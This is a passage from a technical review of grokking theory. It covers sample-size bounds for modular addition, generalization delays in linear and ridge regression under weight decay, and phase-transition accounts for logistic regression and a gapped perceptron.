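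If (i, j) and (j, i) count separately, as in most experiments, the figure is about 2% of the table. The transformers described earlier needed 12% in the most favourable runs and over 25% in others. The count also implies that the critical fraction falls roughly as 1/p, so the 40% found for ten numbers is weak evidence about experiments with p = 97, even though Liu and colleagues note that it agrees with Power and colleagues' experiments.

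### Why a fixed kernel needs the whole table

In the kernel regime the embeddings cannot adapt, so the number of examples needed is different. Rubin and colleagues calculated the kernel of the previous section's quadratic network at infinite width, before the network has learned any features. In units of σ_a², the similarity of two input pairs is 12 if they are identical, 6 if they share one number in the same place, and 4 if they share neither.

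The kernel contains only these three values. Every similarity stays the same if the first numbers are permuted in any way and the second numbers in any other way. The kernel therefore contains no information about which table the network is supposed to learn.

The same fact can be stated in terms of waves. The kernel has the same eigenvalue for all (p − 1)² waves whose two frequencies are both nonzero. The addition table uses only the p − 1 of these with equal frequencies, but regression with this kernel cannot favour them. It has to determine all (p − 1)² coefficients from data, which takes on the order of p² examples, essentially the whole table. Once the weights have adapted, as in the mean-field solution, the eigenvalues can differ and this argument no longer applies.

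The kernel fails on a held-out pair because the only training pairs that resemble it more than average are those in the same row or column of the table. Each answer occurs exactly once in every row and column of an addition table, so all of these neighbours have a different answer from the held-out pair. Extrapolating from them, if anything, pushes accuracy below chance. Each pair's extra similarity to itself still lets the kernel memorize the training set, fitting every pair exactly.

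Mohamadi, Li and colleagues proved a version of this result for a much larger class of kernels in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024). Their theorem covers every kernel method for which permuting the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers changes the predictions only by the same permutations. Gradient descent from independent random weights has this property, and so does the kernel method that approximates it early in training.

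The proof uses the symmetry to turn one task into many. A method that is indifferent to relabelling has the same average error on the true addition table as on all its scrambled versions. But a kernel predictor is always a weighted sum of a limited number of functions, one for each training example and possible answer, and so few functions cannot come close to all the scrambled tables at once. For n training pairs, the average squared error over the whole table is at least about

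1 − n/p² − 1/p

times the error of a network that always outputs zero. A plain lookup table, which stores the training pairs and outputs zero for all others, has a relative error of 1 − n/p². So for large p, no kernel method of this class does noticeably better than a lookup table.

The theorem is about squared error, which can be large even when accuracy is perfect, as it is for the average output in the mean-field solution. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy but do not prove it. The argument about rows and columns suggests that accuracy does have such a limit for the kernel of Rubin and colleagues.

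### Sample sizes for networks that learn features

Mohamadi and colleagues also showed that networks outside the kernel regime can generalize from fewer examples. They considered quadratic networks in which the number of neurons is proportional to p and the largest weight stays below a fixed bound as p grows. If such a network fits all its training pairs with a sufficiently large margin, it also answers most other pairs correctly once n exceeds about p^(5/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is a fraction p^(−1/3) of the table, which slowly goes to zero as p grows.

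A network with 8p neurons, constructed from sines and cosines, meets the conditions, but whether trained networks do is an empirical question. With 2·p^(5/3) examples and a very weak penalty on the largest weight, gradient descent generalized for p between 113 and 433, and the largest weights did not grow with p.

For p = 97, p^(−1/3) is 22%, close to the thresholds measured in transformers. Mohamadi and colleagues say that their bound explains such observations, but their theorem shows only that a certain amount of data is enough, up to an unspecified constant factor. It does not show that networks fail with less data, so it cannot locate a threshold.

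In the other direction, Huang and Li proved the lower bound of order p mentioned in the previous section. It covers learners that treat all answers alike, which means that renaming the answers in the training set changes the predictions only by the same renaming. For large p, a learner of this class that reliably reaches an error rate ε must have at least

n ≥ (p − 1)·(ln(1/ε) − 1)

random examples. For p = 97 and an error of 1%, the formula gives 346 examples, or 3.7% of the table.

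A learner of this kind cannot tell apart the answers that never occur in its training set, so it can only guess among them. After n random examples, about e^(−n/p) of the answers are still missing, which is 13.5% for n = 2p. The bound thus depends on unseen answers and has little to do with addition. It has no effect at the usual training fractions, because a random fifth of the table for p = 97 almost certainly contains every answer.

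Huang and Li also proved that this amount of data is nearly sufficient for sine networks of a fixed small width. If such a network fits about p random examples, up to logarithmic factors, it generalizes. Two sine neurons are enough to represent the task exactly. However, a network this narrow has too few weights to memorize a large training set, so one would not expect much grokking in this setting.

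These bounds imply that, at least when judged by squared error, a model with a fixed kernel that is unchanged by relabelling cannot reproduce a critical fraction that falls with p, which Gromov and Tian both observed. The features have to adapt, as they do in the mean-field theory. The rough extension of that theory to partial tables agrees with the lower bound in its dependence on p. But it also predicts that the threshold vanishes at zero noise, which the bound rules out, at least for ordinary training methods.

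The number of relations on the circle, about 1.84·p, is also of the same order as the lower bound. The bound does not cover the network of Kam and colleagues, which needs only three well-chosen pairs, because renaming the answers would destroy the network's built-in circle.

### An abrupt threshold without competing minima

The number of independent relations is a whole number, so it changes in steps. In the five-number example, one more training pair can fix a position that was free. The probability that a random training set fixes all the positions therefore rises steeply as the set grows, and Liu and colleagues call this rise a phase transition.

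This is not a first-order transition in the sense used here, as we can see from the effective loss for the last of the five points. With two relations, the loss is zero for every x. The third relation adds a term proportional to (x − 4)² to the loss's numerator, which leaves x = 4 as the only minimum. The correct solution minimizes the loss both before and after the third relation is added, and it never has to become lower than a separate minimum across a barrier. Linear regression has a similar threshold, where the number of examples reaches the number of weights.

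A test at p = 10 can't determine whether accuracy would jump or rise continuously in the limit of large p. The outcome depends on how many numbers are still free just below the threshold. Even a jump would not involve metastability, because a quadratic loss has no barriers. Above the threshold, the points reach the line from almost any starting position, and the only obstacle is a small λ₃.

In the effective theory, no force acts on a free point below the threshold, so x stays where it was. A network that first learned the line from the complete table and then continued training on a few pairs would therefore stay on the line and keep its accuracy, however few pairs were left. Varma and colleagues observed the opposite in transformers, a loss of accuracy they call ungrokking. Some force must have driven their transformers away from a solution that still fitted all the training data. Counting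 relations cannot explain that force, because it only determines which solutions fit and does not rank them.

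## Linear regression: a delay without a change in what is learned

We can find how many examples determine the answer by counting relations, but not how long training takes to find it. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) calculate both for linear regression, with a student and a teacher that each compute a weighted sum of d inputs. The student fits its n training examples long before it predicts new ones accurately, even though it has no hidden layer and its loss has no barriers.

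### One error measured in two ways

The inputs are independent Gaussian variables of variance 1. If the student has weights w and the teacher w*, the student's error on an input x is D·x, with D = w − w*. The average squared error over all possible inputs is the test loss,

L_test = |D|².

Over the n training inputs, the average is

L_train = D·(CD),

where C is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, whose entries are the averages of xᵢxⱼ over the n examples. For all possible inputs, the covariance matrix is the identity. Both losses therefore measure the length of the same vector D, but with different covariance matrices.

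Training acts only on L_train. In gradient flow, the limit of very small steps,

dD/dt = −2η·CD,

where η is the learning rate. Along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue ν, the error shrinks as exp(−2ηνt). A small ν means that the training inputs hardly vary in that direction. An error there adds its full square to the test loss but only ν times its square to the training loss, and training removes it slowly for the same reason. The training loss can therefore be tiny while these errors remain.

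At the start, D has a random direction and a length of about 1. In a large system the losses are then

L_train = ⟨ν·exp(−4ηνt)⟩ and L_test = ⟨exp(−4ηνt)⟩,

where the brackets denote an average over the eigenvalues of C. If r = d/n is below 1, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has the density

√((ν₊ − ν)(ν − ν₋)) / (2πrν) between ν₋ = (1 − √r)² and ν₊ = (1 + √r)².

With ten examples per input dimension (r = 0.1), the eigenvalues lie between 0.47 and 1.73, so training reduces all errors at similar rates. At r = 0.9 they range from 0.0026 to 3.80.

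Late in training, only errors with ν close to ν₋ are left. The test loss is then about L_train/ν₋, and both losses fall roughly as exp(−4ην₋t). To reach a level that the training loss has already reached, the test loss needs an extra time of ln(1/ν₋)/(4ην₋), or

Δt = ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

For η = 0.01 this gives a delay of about 41 steps at r = 0.1, 716 at r = 0.5 and 56,000 at r = 0.9.

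### How a cutoff creates a moment of generalization

Regression predictions differ only in the size of their errors, so Levi and colleagues define accuracy by counting a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff ε. The errors are Gaussian with variance L, so the accuracy is erf(√(ε/(2L))), which reaches 95% when the loss L has fallen to ε/4. Solving the loss equations for η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the values in their main experiments, gives the following numbers of steps.

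| r | 95% on training inputs | 95% on new inputs | Delay | Delay by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 273 | 296 | 23 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 725 | 1,156 | 431 | 716 |
| 0.9 | 2,400 | 22,900 | 20,500 | 56,000 |

The formula overestimates Δt here by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8, because it holds only in the limit of very small ε. With ε = 0.001, the losses reach the cutoff before the smallest eigenvalues dominate completely.

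At r = 0.9, the training accuracy reaches 95% at step 2,400. By then the test loss has already fallen from 1 to 0.022, but the cutoff is so strict that only 17% of the student's predictions on new inputs count as correct. The test accuracy reaches 50% near step 10,600 and 95% near step 22,900. With ε = 0.1, the delay in the same run would be about 2,000 steps instead of 20,500. Nothing special happens to the weights when the loss crosses the cutoff, so Levi and colleagues call the apparent transition an artifact of the accuracy measure.

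Other settings change the delay partly through the cutoff. Larger initial weights for the student increase both losses by the same factor, which has the same effect as a stricter cutoff. Adding outputs slows training, which lengthens the delay, but in this set-up it also reduces the initial error per output to 1 divided by the number of outputs. With enough outputs, nearly all predictions count as correct almost from the start, so there is no delay. At r = 0.9, the delay is longest with about 50 outputs.

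After rescaling the learning rate, Levi and colleagues also found that their formulas agreed well with results from a network with 200 hidden tanh neurons. They expect such agreement for wide networks, which approach the kernel regime, so this finding doesn't extend the result to feature learning.

### A continuous threshold at one example per weight

If n is smaller than d, the training inputs span only n of the d directions. The error in the other directions has no effect on the training loss, so training never changes it. On average, the share of the initial error that remains forever is

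1 − 1/r = 1 − n/d.

Each additional example removes another 1/d of the initial error until none is left at n = d. This is a data threshold because the student fits its examples at any n but generalizes perfectly only when n ≥ d. The final error has a kink at the threshold but no jump, so the transition is continuous.

The final accuracy rises steeply near n = d, which could wrongly suggest a change in what is learned. For a cutoff of ε = 0.001, the accuracy after unlimited training is 8% at n = 0.9d, 25% at n = 0.99d and 100% from n = d onwards. A smaller cutoff makes the rise steeper.

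The training time also diverges at the threshold. At r = 1, the smallest eigenvalues reach zero and the test loss falls only as 1/√t. The student needs about 2,700 steps to reach 95% on its training inputs and about 130 million to reach it on new ones. An experimenter who stopped after 10,000 steps would record a failure even at r = 0.9, with 11% more examples than the threshold requires. This slowdown involves no metastable state, because the loss is quadratic and always decreases along the path to its minimum.

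### What weight decay can and cannot repair

Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the student's weights by a fraction ηλ at every step. If n is larger than d, this leaves the student's weights slightly smaller than the teacher's, and the gap is largest in the directions with small ν. For small λ, the final test loss is proportional to λ²/(1 − r)³. At r = 0.9 and λ = 0.01 it is about 0.004, which is 16 times the maximum loss for 95% accuracy, so the student never reaches that accuracy.

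If n is smaller than d, only weight decay changes the student's weights in the directions that the training inputs miss. It shrinks them as exp(−ηλt) to zero, not to the teacher's weights, about which the data contain no information in these directions. Levi and colleagues gave the student's initial weights the same size as the teacher's, so weight decay halves the error that would otherwise remain. If the student's initial weights are much larger than the teacher's, weight decay removes nearly all of this error, after a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ).

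*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) studies this second case and gives the first complete proof of grokking in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The student is linear in d fixed features of the input, with d larger than n, and the inputs need not be Gaussian. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training loss is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test loss is at most c, where c is at least ε.

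The proof gives three guarantees, which hold together with high probability. The training loss falls below ε within a time that does not depend on λ. The test loss stays above c until at least

t₂ ≥ ln[(d − n)·s² / (2·(√(c/σ) + |w*|)²)] / (4ηλ),

where s² is the variance of the initial weights and σ the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. Finally, the test loss falls below ε and stays there. Since t₁ has a fixed upper bound and t₂ grows as 1/λ, a sufficiently small λ makes the delay as long as one likes.

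The result requires that some choice of weights reproduce the teacher exactly and that the feature vectors have a bounded length b. The number of examples must be at least of order b⁴|w*|⁴/ε². The number of features must exceed n by a margin that increases with |w*|²/s², so the student starts with much larger weights than the teacher. Both λ and η must also be small enough.

Xu and colleagues tested their bounds with n = 100, d = 1,000, λ = 0.0001, η = 1 and a cutoff of 0.01 for both losses. For these settings, the bounds imply that the student fits the data within about 1,500 steps and does not generalize before step 12,000. A direct estimate from the exponential decay puts generalization at about step 23,000.

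The features in this experiment have variance 1/d and the teacher's weight vector has length 1, so a student that always outputs zero would have a test loss of 0.001, a tenth of the cutoff. Late generalization here therefore means that the student has lost its random initial weights, which doesn't require learning anything about the teacher. The theorem also covers teachers for which zero would be a poor answer, but the student must then learn what it can about them while it fits the data, because weight decay afterwards only removes what is in the weights.

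An earlier experiment also fits this account. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced grokking in a linear model with four features and two training points, but only with weight decay and very uneven initial weights. Two points leave two of the four directions undetermined, so without weight decay the weights could not have changed in those directions. Levi and colleagues did not need weight decay to produce a delay because they had more examples than weights.

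Xu and colleagues also trained non-linear networks. In one experiment, the hidden layer had fixed random weights and the teacher was a single ReLU neuron. In another, they trained both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons to output zero for every input. Smaller weight decay delayed generalization in both cases, as in the linear model. Neither experiment tests whether the delay law holds when a task requires a new representation, because the first network cannot learn features and the second does not need to. Xu and colleagues report that they could not prove grokking for a transition from the kernel regime to feature learning.

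### Several linear layers

If the student has more than one linear layer, weight decay also tends to concentrate the learned map in a few directions, which changes what the network has learned. Suppose that L layers together multiply some direction by s. Their total squared weight is smallest, at L·s^(2/L), when every layer contributes the same factor s^(1/L). Weight decay on the separate layers therefore acts on the whole map as a penalty on the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With two layers, the penalty is larger for singular values of 1 and 1 than for 1.41 and 0, although the two maps have the same total squared weight in a single layer.

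*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) compares how long fitting and simplification take in deep linear networks. If the margin by which the right answer leads grows at a steady rate, the training loss falls exponentially, so each further reduction by a factor of 100 takes the same number of steps. The remaining excess in the regularized loss, which represents the simplification still to be done, falls only as a power of time. In one case the theory allows, it falls as 1/t², so a further reduction by a factor of 100 takes nine times as long as training has already run.

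Tan and colleagues assume that the margin grows steadily and that the loss has a particular shape near its minimum, and this shape determines the power of t. They derive the separation of the two timescales from these assumptions but do not show that training satisfies them. The results extend to a ReLU network only while the set of active neurons stays the same for every training example.

### Delay laws on modular arithmetic

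Linear theory makes a simple prediction for trained networks with weight decay: the delay should be proportional to 1/(ηλ). Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the linear case exactly for training with momentum, where each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one. The delay is then about

((1 − β)/(ηλ))·ln(initial size / final size),

where the sizes refer to the part of the weights that affects new inputs but not the training inputs. The factor 1 − β disappears if weight decay acts on the weights directly and not through the gradient, so at β = 0.95 the choice between the two methods changes the delay by a factor of 20.

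Kim then trained a two-layer network with quadratic activation on addition modulo 17, using 55% of the pairs. In the main run, the network fitted the training pairs after about 400 steps and reached 90% accuracy on the held-out pairs after about 10,500. Across runs with different values of η, λ and β, the time to reach 90% was proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) raised to the power 1.01, but all runs used the same data split and initial weights.

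The linear theory matched the scaling better than the mechanism. Kim determined at step 2,000 which directions in weight space affected only the held-out pairs. According to the theory, the weights along these directions should shrink in step with the late fall in test loss, but they shrank several times more slowly. Kim concludes that the directions had rotated, which is consistent with feature learning. A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) is therefore compatible with learning new features, so it cannot show that a network behaves like a linear model.

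Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a similar law based on the total size of the weights:

delay ∝ ln(V_fit/V_gen)/(ηλ),

where V_fit and V_gen are the squared lengths of the weight vector when the network has fitted the data and when it has generalized. The idea is that weight decay has to shrink a large memorizing solution to the size of a smaller, generalizing one. The derivation assumes that the network is approximately linear in its weights after fitting.

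Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on half of the pairs for p = 97. As the weight decay λ rose from 0.1 to 1, the average time to generalize fell from 12,700 to 2,100 steps. Corrected for the size ratio, the delays were proportional to 1/λ to within a factor of about 1.4. At λ = 2 only three of ten runs generalized, and at λ = 5 none did, because strong weight decay kept the weights from becoming large. No run with λ of 0.01 or less generalized within 15,000 steps, and they treat this as a separate regime. However, their law implies a delay on the order of 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01, so these runs may have been too short.

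They also report that the squared length shrank by 0.14% per step, and they attribute the excess over ηλ = 0.1% to the optimizer. But if each weight shrinks by 0.1%, its square shrinks by about 0.2%. By this comparison, the weights shrank more slowly than under weight decay alone, as expected if they still had to fit the data.

A later experiment by an overlapping group contradicts the literal version of this mechanism. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) rescaled the weights of a two-layer network after every step to hold their total length fixed. In a linear model, fixing the length at too large a value would prevent generalization, because the data fix the weights in the directions they reach and the remaining weights could not shrink. The two-layer network still generalized, but it took about nine times as long when the length was held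 15% above its usual value at generalization as when it was held 15% below.

In these networks, the size of the weights strongly affects how long generalization takes, but the weights do not have to shrink to a particular size first. Weight decay isn't always necessary either, since Gromov's network grokked modular addition without it.

### Is this grokking?

One can object that linear regression has little to do with the grokking seen in modular addition. The linear student receives suitable features from the start and only has to find their coefficients. Mohamadi and colleagues proved for squared error that fixed features that treat all symbols alike fail on modular addition unless the training set contains nearly the whole table. A network that generalizes from a third of the table must therefore have changed its features, and no linear model describes that change.

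The objection is correct, but the delay is still not evidence for a first-order transition. Linear regression has a quadratic loss and a final error that changes continuously, yet it also has a data threshold, a long delay just above it, hardly any delay far above it, and a steep rise in accuracy. Observing only these features in a transformer is therefore not enough to infer that two minima compete.

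Training time also grows steeply near the threshold in linear regression, so this growth is not specific to a first-order transition. Near r = 1, Δt grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the threshold. With a threshold at 21.5%, an inverse-square law predicts that training time grows by a factor of about six as the training fraction falls from 30% to 25%. The measurements of Power and colleagues imply a factor of five to eight. The law fits less well in detail, because the predicted increase per percentage point of data removed rises from 28% to 65% over this range, whereas they measured 40 to 50%.

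Some observations can rule out the linear mechanism. In the model without weight decay, the equations above give

dL_test/dt = −4η·L_train,

so the test loss always falls, and it falls ever more slowly as the training loss vanishes. On a logarithmic time axis this can look like a plateau followed by a drop, but on an ordinary axis the fall never speeds up. In the narrow networks of Rubin and colleagues, the test error stayed level or rose slightly for a long time before it dropped sharply. That is a different process, though not necessarily a first-order one. A feature that grows in proportion to its own size also produces an accelerating fall in test loss, without any barrier.

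Ungrokking, the loss of accuracy after a cut in the training data, is not decisive evidence of a first-order transition either, because a linear model can show it too. If a linear student learns the teacher from more than d examples and then continues training on fewer than d, weight decay gradually erases the part of the solution that the remaining examples don't determine. But with weight decay the linear model has a single minimum, so the retrained student and a fresh one end up with the same weights if both train long enough on the same examples. A permanent difference between them would require more than one stable state.

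## Linear classifiers near the edge of separability

A classifier only has to get the sign of its output right, so many weight vectors can fit the same training set. Two solved models show how a linear classifier can move from a bad fit to a good one. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) study logistic regression and find a sharp data threshold. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) study a perceptron whose two classes have a gap between them, and describe the moment when its test error reaches zero as a phase transition.

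### One signal coordinate and many noise coordinates

In the model of Beck and colleagues, the first coordinate of each input is its label, +1 or −1, times a constant. The other d coordinates are Gaussian noise that has nothing to do with the label. If we multiply every input by its label, the noise keeps its distribution and the first coordinate becomes the same for all examples. The task is then equivalent to one in which all examples have the same label. With the constant rescaled to 1, the student's output is

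b + S·x,

where x is the noise, b is the weight on the signal and S contains the d weights on the noise. An answer is right if the output is positive. The standard deviation of each noise coordinate, σ, measures how strong the noise is compared with the signal.

On new inputs, S·x is Gaussian with standard deviation σ|S|, so the test accuracy is

½·[1 + erf(b/(σ|S|√2))].

It approaches 100% only if b becomes infinitely large compared with |S|. On the training set, the student can reach 100% without the signal if some noise weights S make S·x positive for all n examples at once. If such an S exists, Beck and colleagues call the training set linearly separable from the origin, because all the examples lie on one side of a plane through the origin.

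### Why the threshold is at two examples per dimension

We can find the probability of separability by counting. Each example x defines a plane of weight vectors with S·x = 0. Together, the n planes cut the space of weight vectors into regions, and each region corresponds to one pattern of signs that some S can produce on the examples. For points in general position, the number of regions is

2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

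where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. There are 2ⁿ conceivable patterns. The noise is symmetric around the origin, so the all-positive pattern is as likely to be achievable as any other. Its probability is therefore the number of regions divided by 2ⁿ, a result known as Wendel's theorem. This equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

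The probability that a training set is separable is exactly one half at n = 2d, or r = 1/2, and it changes more sharply with r as the system grows. At r = 0.48, about 21% of training sets with 400 examples are separable, compared with a fraction of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for sets with 40,000. In the infinite-size limit, every training set is separable above r = 1/2 and none is below. This result depends only on the inputs' symmetry and general position, so the threshold is the same for many non-Gaussian distributions.

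### What the student learns on each side

The logistic loss of an example is ln(1 + e^−(b + S·x)), which for large outputs is close to e^−(b + S·x). Late in training, the total loss is thus approximately

e^(−b) · (average of e^(−S·x) over the training examples).

The factor e^(−b) affects how fast S moves but not its path. If the training set is not separable, every direction of S makes S·x negative for at least one example, and the exponential of that example grows without bound as S gets longer. The average therefore has a minimum at some finite S_∞. S converges to S_∞ while b keeps growing like the logarithm of time, so test accuracy tends to 100%.

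If the training set is separable, S can also grow forever. Beck and colleagues use a theorem by Soudry and colleagues, which implies that gradient descent converges in direction to the smallest weights, measured by |S|² + b², for which all outputs are at least 1. Using only the signal costs b² = 1. Using only the noise costs |S|² = 1/M², where M is the margin, the largest distance that a plane through the origin can keep from all the examples on one side of it. A mixture of the two is cheaper than either, and the best mixture has b/|S| = 1/M. The final test accuracy is therefore

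½·[1 + erf(1/(σM√2))].

The margin vanishes as r approaches ½ from above, so the final accuracy tends to one and is continuous at the threshold. Gardner's formula for the margin of random points gives M ≈ 1.25·σ·(r − ½) close to the threshold. With σ = 5, as in the main experiments, the final accuracy is 99.9% for r = 0.51, 95% for r = 0.52, 63% for r = 0.6 and 55% for r = 0.8. Near r = ½ the error shrinks faster than any power of r − ½, so the accuracy has no kink there, unlike the final error in linear regression. An experimenter who counted runs above 90% accuracy as successes would put the threshold near r = 0.525.

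The test loss, by contrast, goes to zero below the threshold but grows without limit above it, because the student assigns ever higher confidence to its remaining mistakes. Whether the transition looks continuous therefore depends on the quantity plotted. The loss is convex, so it has no barriers and there is no metastable state in either case.

### Two points on a line

Beck and colleagues explain the delay with a one-dimensional version that has only two training points. One of them represents the examples that favour a larger noise weight, and the other represents the examples that resist it. In units of σ, the points are at 1 and −δ, with δ = 1 − 2r. For positive δ the origin lies between them, so they are not separable. The part of the loss that depends on the noise weight S (now a single number, also rescaled by σ) is

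½·(e^(−S) + e^(δS)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(−S) = δ·e^(δS), or

S_∞ = ln(1/δ)/(1 + δ).

This diverges as δ goes to zero, so just below the threshold the student first acquires a large weight on noise. The signal weight b has to outgrow it, but b increases only as ln(ηt/2), where η is the learning rate. For a test accuracy of 95%, b must reach 1.645·S_∞.

If the noise is so strong that S reaches S_∞ almost immediately, a hand calculation gives a time to 95% accuracy of about 45/η for r = 0.45, 3,400/η for r = 0.495 and 170,000/η for r = 0.4995. Close to the threshold, this time grows as δ^(−1.645), but the model classifies the two training points correctly almost from the start. The delay is even longer for losses than for accuracies. By the formula of Beck and colleagues, the test loss reaches a given very low level about 2·exp(½·ln²δ) times later than the training loss,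 or about 80,000 times later at r = 0.495.

Physicists call this behaviour critical slowing down. Near a continuous transition, the minimum of the free energy flattens, so the force that returns the system to it weakens. In the two-point model, the curvature of the loss at S_∞ is about δ/2, which vanishes at the threshold. The student's loss decreases throughout training, with no barrier to cross, but it decreases slowly near the threshold because the gradient is small.

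Beck and colleagues show that the delay grows without limit only if r approaches 1/2 and σ also goes to infinity. At σ = 5, the two-point student would reach 95% accuracy after a training time of about 14,000/η even exactly at the threshold, because its noise weight grows too slowly to get far ahead of b. Strong noise is equivalent to a weak signal here, so the delay in this model comes from both a weak signal and closeness to the threshold.

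In simulations of the full model with 40,000 examples, the test loss rose before falling and the test accuracy clearly lagged, but both happened only when r was slightly below 1/2. The accuracy still improved from the beginning, whereas in the experiments of Power and colleagues it stayed low for a long time. Beck and colleagues consider this difference superficial, and obtained an initial plateau at 50% accuracy by switching to the Adam optimizer at r = 0.495. The results also depend on a noiseless signal. With enough noise added to the signal coordinate, generalization still came late but was no longer perfect.

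### Does grokking always occur near a critical point?

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general occurs near critical points, where a fitting solution and a generalizing solution exchange stability. As support, they cite the linear regression model, the theory of Rubin and colleagues, and the long delays that Power and colleagues saw near the smallest sufficient training fraction. These examples involve different kinds of transition. The delay in linear regression comes from a flat direction, whereas one would expect a barrier at a first-order transition. Beck and colleagues don't claim that separability is the mechanism in every example, and they say they cannot prove the conjecture.

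Long delays far from any critical point would count against it. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied almost the same data with squared loss, which moves the threshold to r = 1. Their student's weight on the signal is a product of two trainable numbers, so it grows in proportion to its own size. Below the threshold, the time to generalize is proportional to

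1/(2s(1 − r)),

where s is the strength of the signal. At any fixed r below 1, a weak enough signal therefore makes the delay as long as one likes, without weight decay. Only at the edge itself does closeness to the threshold add a further delay, proportional to ln(1/(1 − r)).

This contradicts the conjecture if "near a critical point" means near the data threshold. But the delay counts as grokking only if the student also fits its training set early. By a rough calculation, the noise coordinates alone let the student get about 99.9% of the training labels right at r = 0.9, but only 84% at r = 0.5, so a nearly perfect early fit in this model requires r to be fairly close to 1.

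Other evidence comes from changing the delay while keeping the amount of data fixed. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, a 2025 paper on modular addition with 70% of the pairs, scaling up the initial weights turned ordinary learning into grokking, with the same architecture and regularization. The ridge regression theorem of Xu and colleagues likewise holds for any number of surplus features, and a small weight decay produces the delay.

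Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, later found a broad range of this kind in their model. They added a penalty on large outputs, which gives every example a finite best output z*. The student can reach z* on all examples by using only the signal, and if n > d, no other weights achieve this. Any such penalty, however weak, therefore moves the threshold from r = 1/2 to r = 1 and halves the number of examples needed. Between these values, a student with a weak penalty first overfits and then generalizes, with a delay that diverges as the penalty goes to zero. Their example at r = 0.7 is far from both thresholds.

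One can keep a weaker form of the conjecture by counting a zero penalty as a critical point, since at r = 0.7 the final accuracy jumps to 100% as soon as the penalty is positive. A vanishing signal could count as a critical point too. This version implies little more than that a long delay needs some slow process, and it no longer predicts that the delay depends on closeness to the data threshold.

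The narrower version is testable because it predicts that training time diverges at a finite number of examples. *Predator-Prey Model*, a 2025 paper with experiments on addition modulo 139, instead reports that the time to grok falls exponentially as the training set grows, and an exponential does not diverge at any finite size. Power and colleagues' measurements are also roughly exponential, but a power law can look similar over a short range, so a decisive test would need runs much closer to the threshold.

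### A classifier with a gap between its classes

The perceptron of Žunkovič and Ilievski is simpler, and its one-dimensional version takes only a few lines to solve. The positive examples lie to the right of a point ε, and their density falls exponentially with distance from it. The negative examples are their mirror image about zero, which leaves a gap of width 2ε between the classes. The student classifies an input x by the sign of x − b, where the cutoff b is its only parameter. It makes no errors on new inputs if b is inside the gap.

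Training minimizes the squared difference between x − b and the label. For equal numbers of positive and negative examples, gradient flow gives

db/dt = x̄ − b,

where x̄ is the average of all training inputs. The cutoff therefore moves exponentially towards x̄:

b(t) = x̄ + (b(0) − x̄)·e^(−t).

Suppose that it starts on the right, among the positive examples. Then it misclassifies the positive inputs between ε and b, and the test error is

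½·(1 − e^(−(b − ε))).

If x̄ is inside the gap, b reaches ε at a finite time t_ε. Just before that, b − ε ≈ (ε − x̄)·(t_ε − t), so the test error is approximately

½·(ε − x̄)·(t_ε − t).

The test error falls linearly to zero and then stays there. Žunkovič and Ilievski take this error as the order parameter and call the transition second-order, with a critical exponent of one.

The control parameter of this transition is training time, not the amount of data. The transition occurs within a single run, when one number passes the edge of a distribution, and it would happen the same way if the student had no alternative solution. The set of possible test inputs plays the role of the infinite system, since the error on a finite test set would fall in steps. The result describes how a run ends and has no direct bearing on whether the data threshold is first-order.

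The training error vanishes earlier, when b passes the leftmost positive training example, x_min. The grokking delay is therefore

ln((x_min − x̄)/(ε − x̄)).

For ε = 1 and x̄ = 0.7 with ten examples per class, x_min is typically about 1.1, which gives a delay of only 0.3 in units of the relaxation time. To produce a visible delay, Žunkovič and Ilievski shifted all the examples outwards by 5, which raises the delay to about 2.9. The chance of drawing such a training set is about e^(−100). Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) wrote in the preprint that the set-up shows grokking by construction, but in the published version they state that typical training sets do not show it. The delay also diverges as x̄ approaches the edge of the gap, but only logarithmically, and the relaxation rate stays the same, so this isn't critical slowing down.

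### The probability of perfect generalization

Since b ends at x̄, a training set permits perfect generalization only if x̄ lies between −ε and ε. Žunkovič and Ilievski call the probability of drawing such a set the grokking probability, although it includes runs without any delay. For two examples per class it is

1 − (1 + 2ε)·e^(−4ε),

or 0.20 at ε = 0.1 and 0.73 at ε = 0.5.

With k examples per class, x̄ has variance 1/(2k), and for large k the probability is close to erf(ε√k). At ε = 0.1 this gives about 0.35 for ten examples per class, 0.84 for a hundred and almost 1 for a thousand. The rise is smooth, with no threshold. The probability depends only on the product ε√k, so a smaller gap requires more examples but doesn't change the curve's shape on a logarithmic scale. In the model of Beck and colleagues, by contrast, the dimension grows with the number of examples, and the probability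 becomes a step.

Of the two common weight penalties, an L2 penalty of strength λ₂ on b² multiplies the effective gap by 1 + λ₂, while an L1 penalty of strength λ₁ on |b| adds λ₁ to it. With ε = 0.01 and two examples per class, the probability of success is 2.0% without a penalty, 2.2% with λ₂ = 0.1 and 21% with λ₁ = 0.1. However, both penalties have a built-in advantage in this model, because they pull b towards zero, which is the centre of the gap by construction.

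### Two balls in d dimensions

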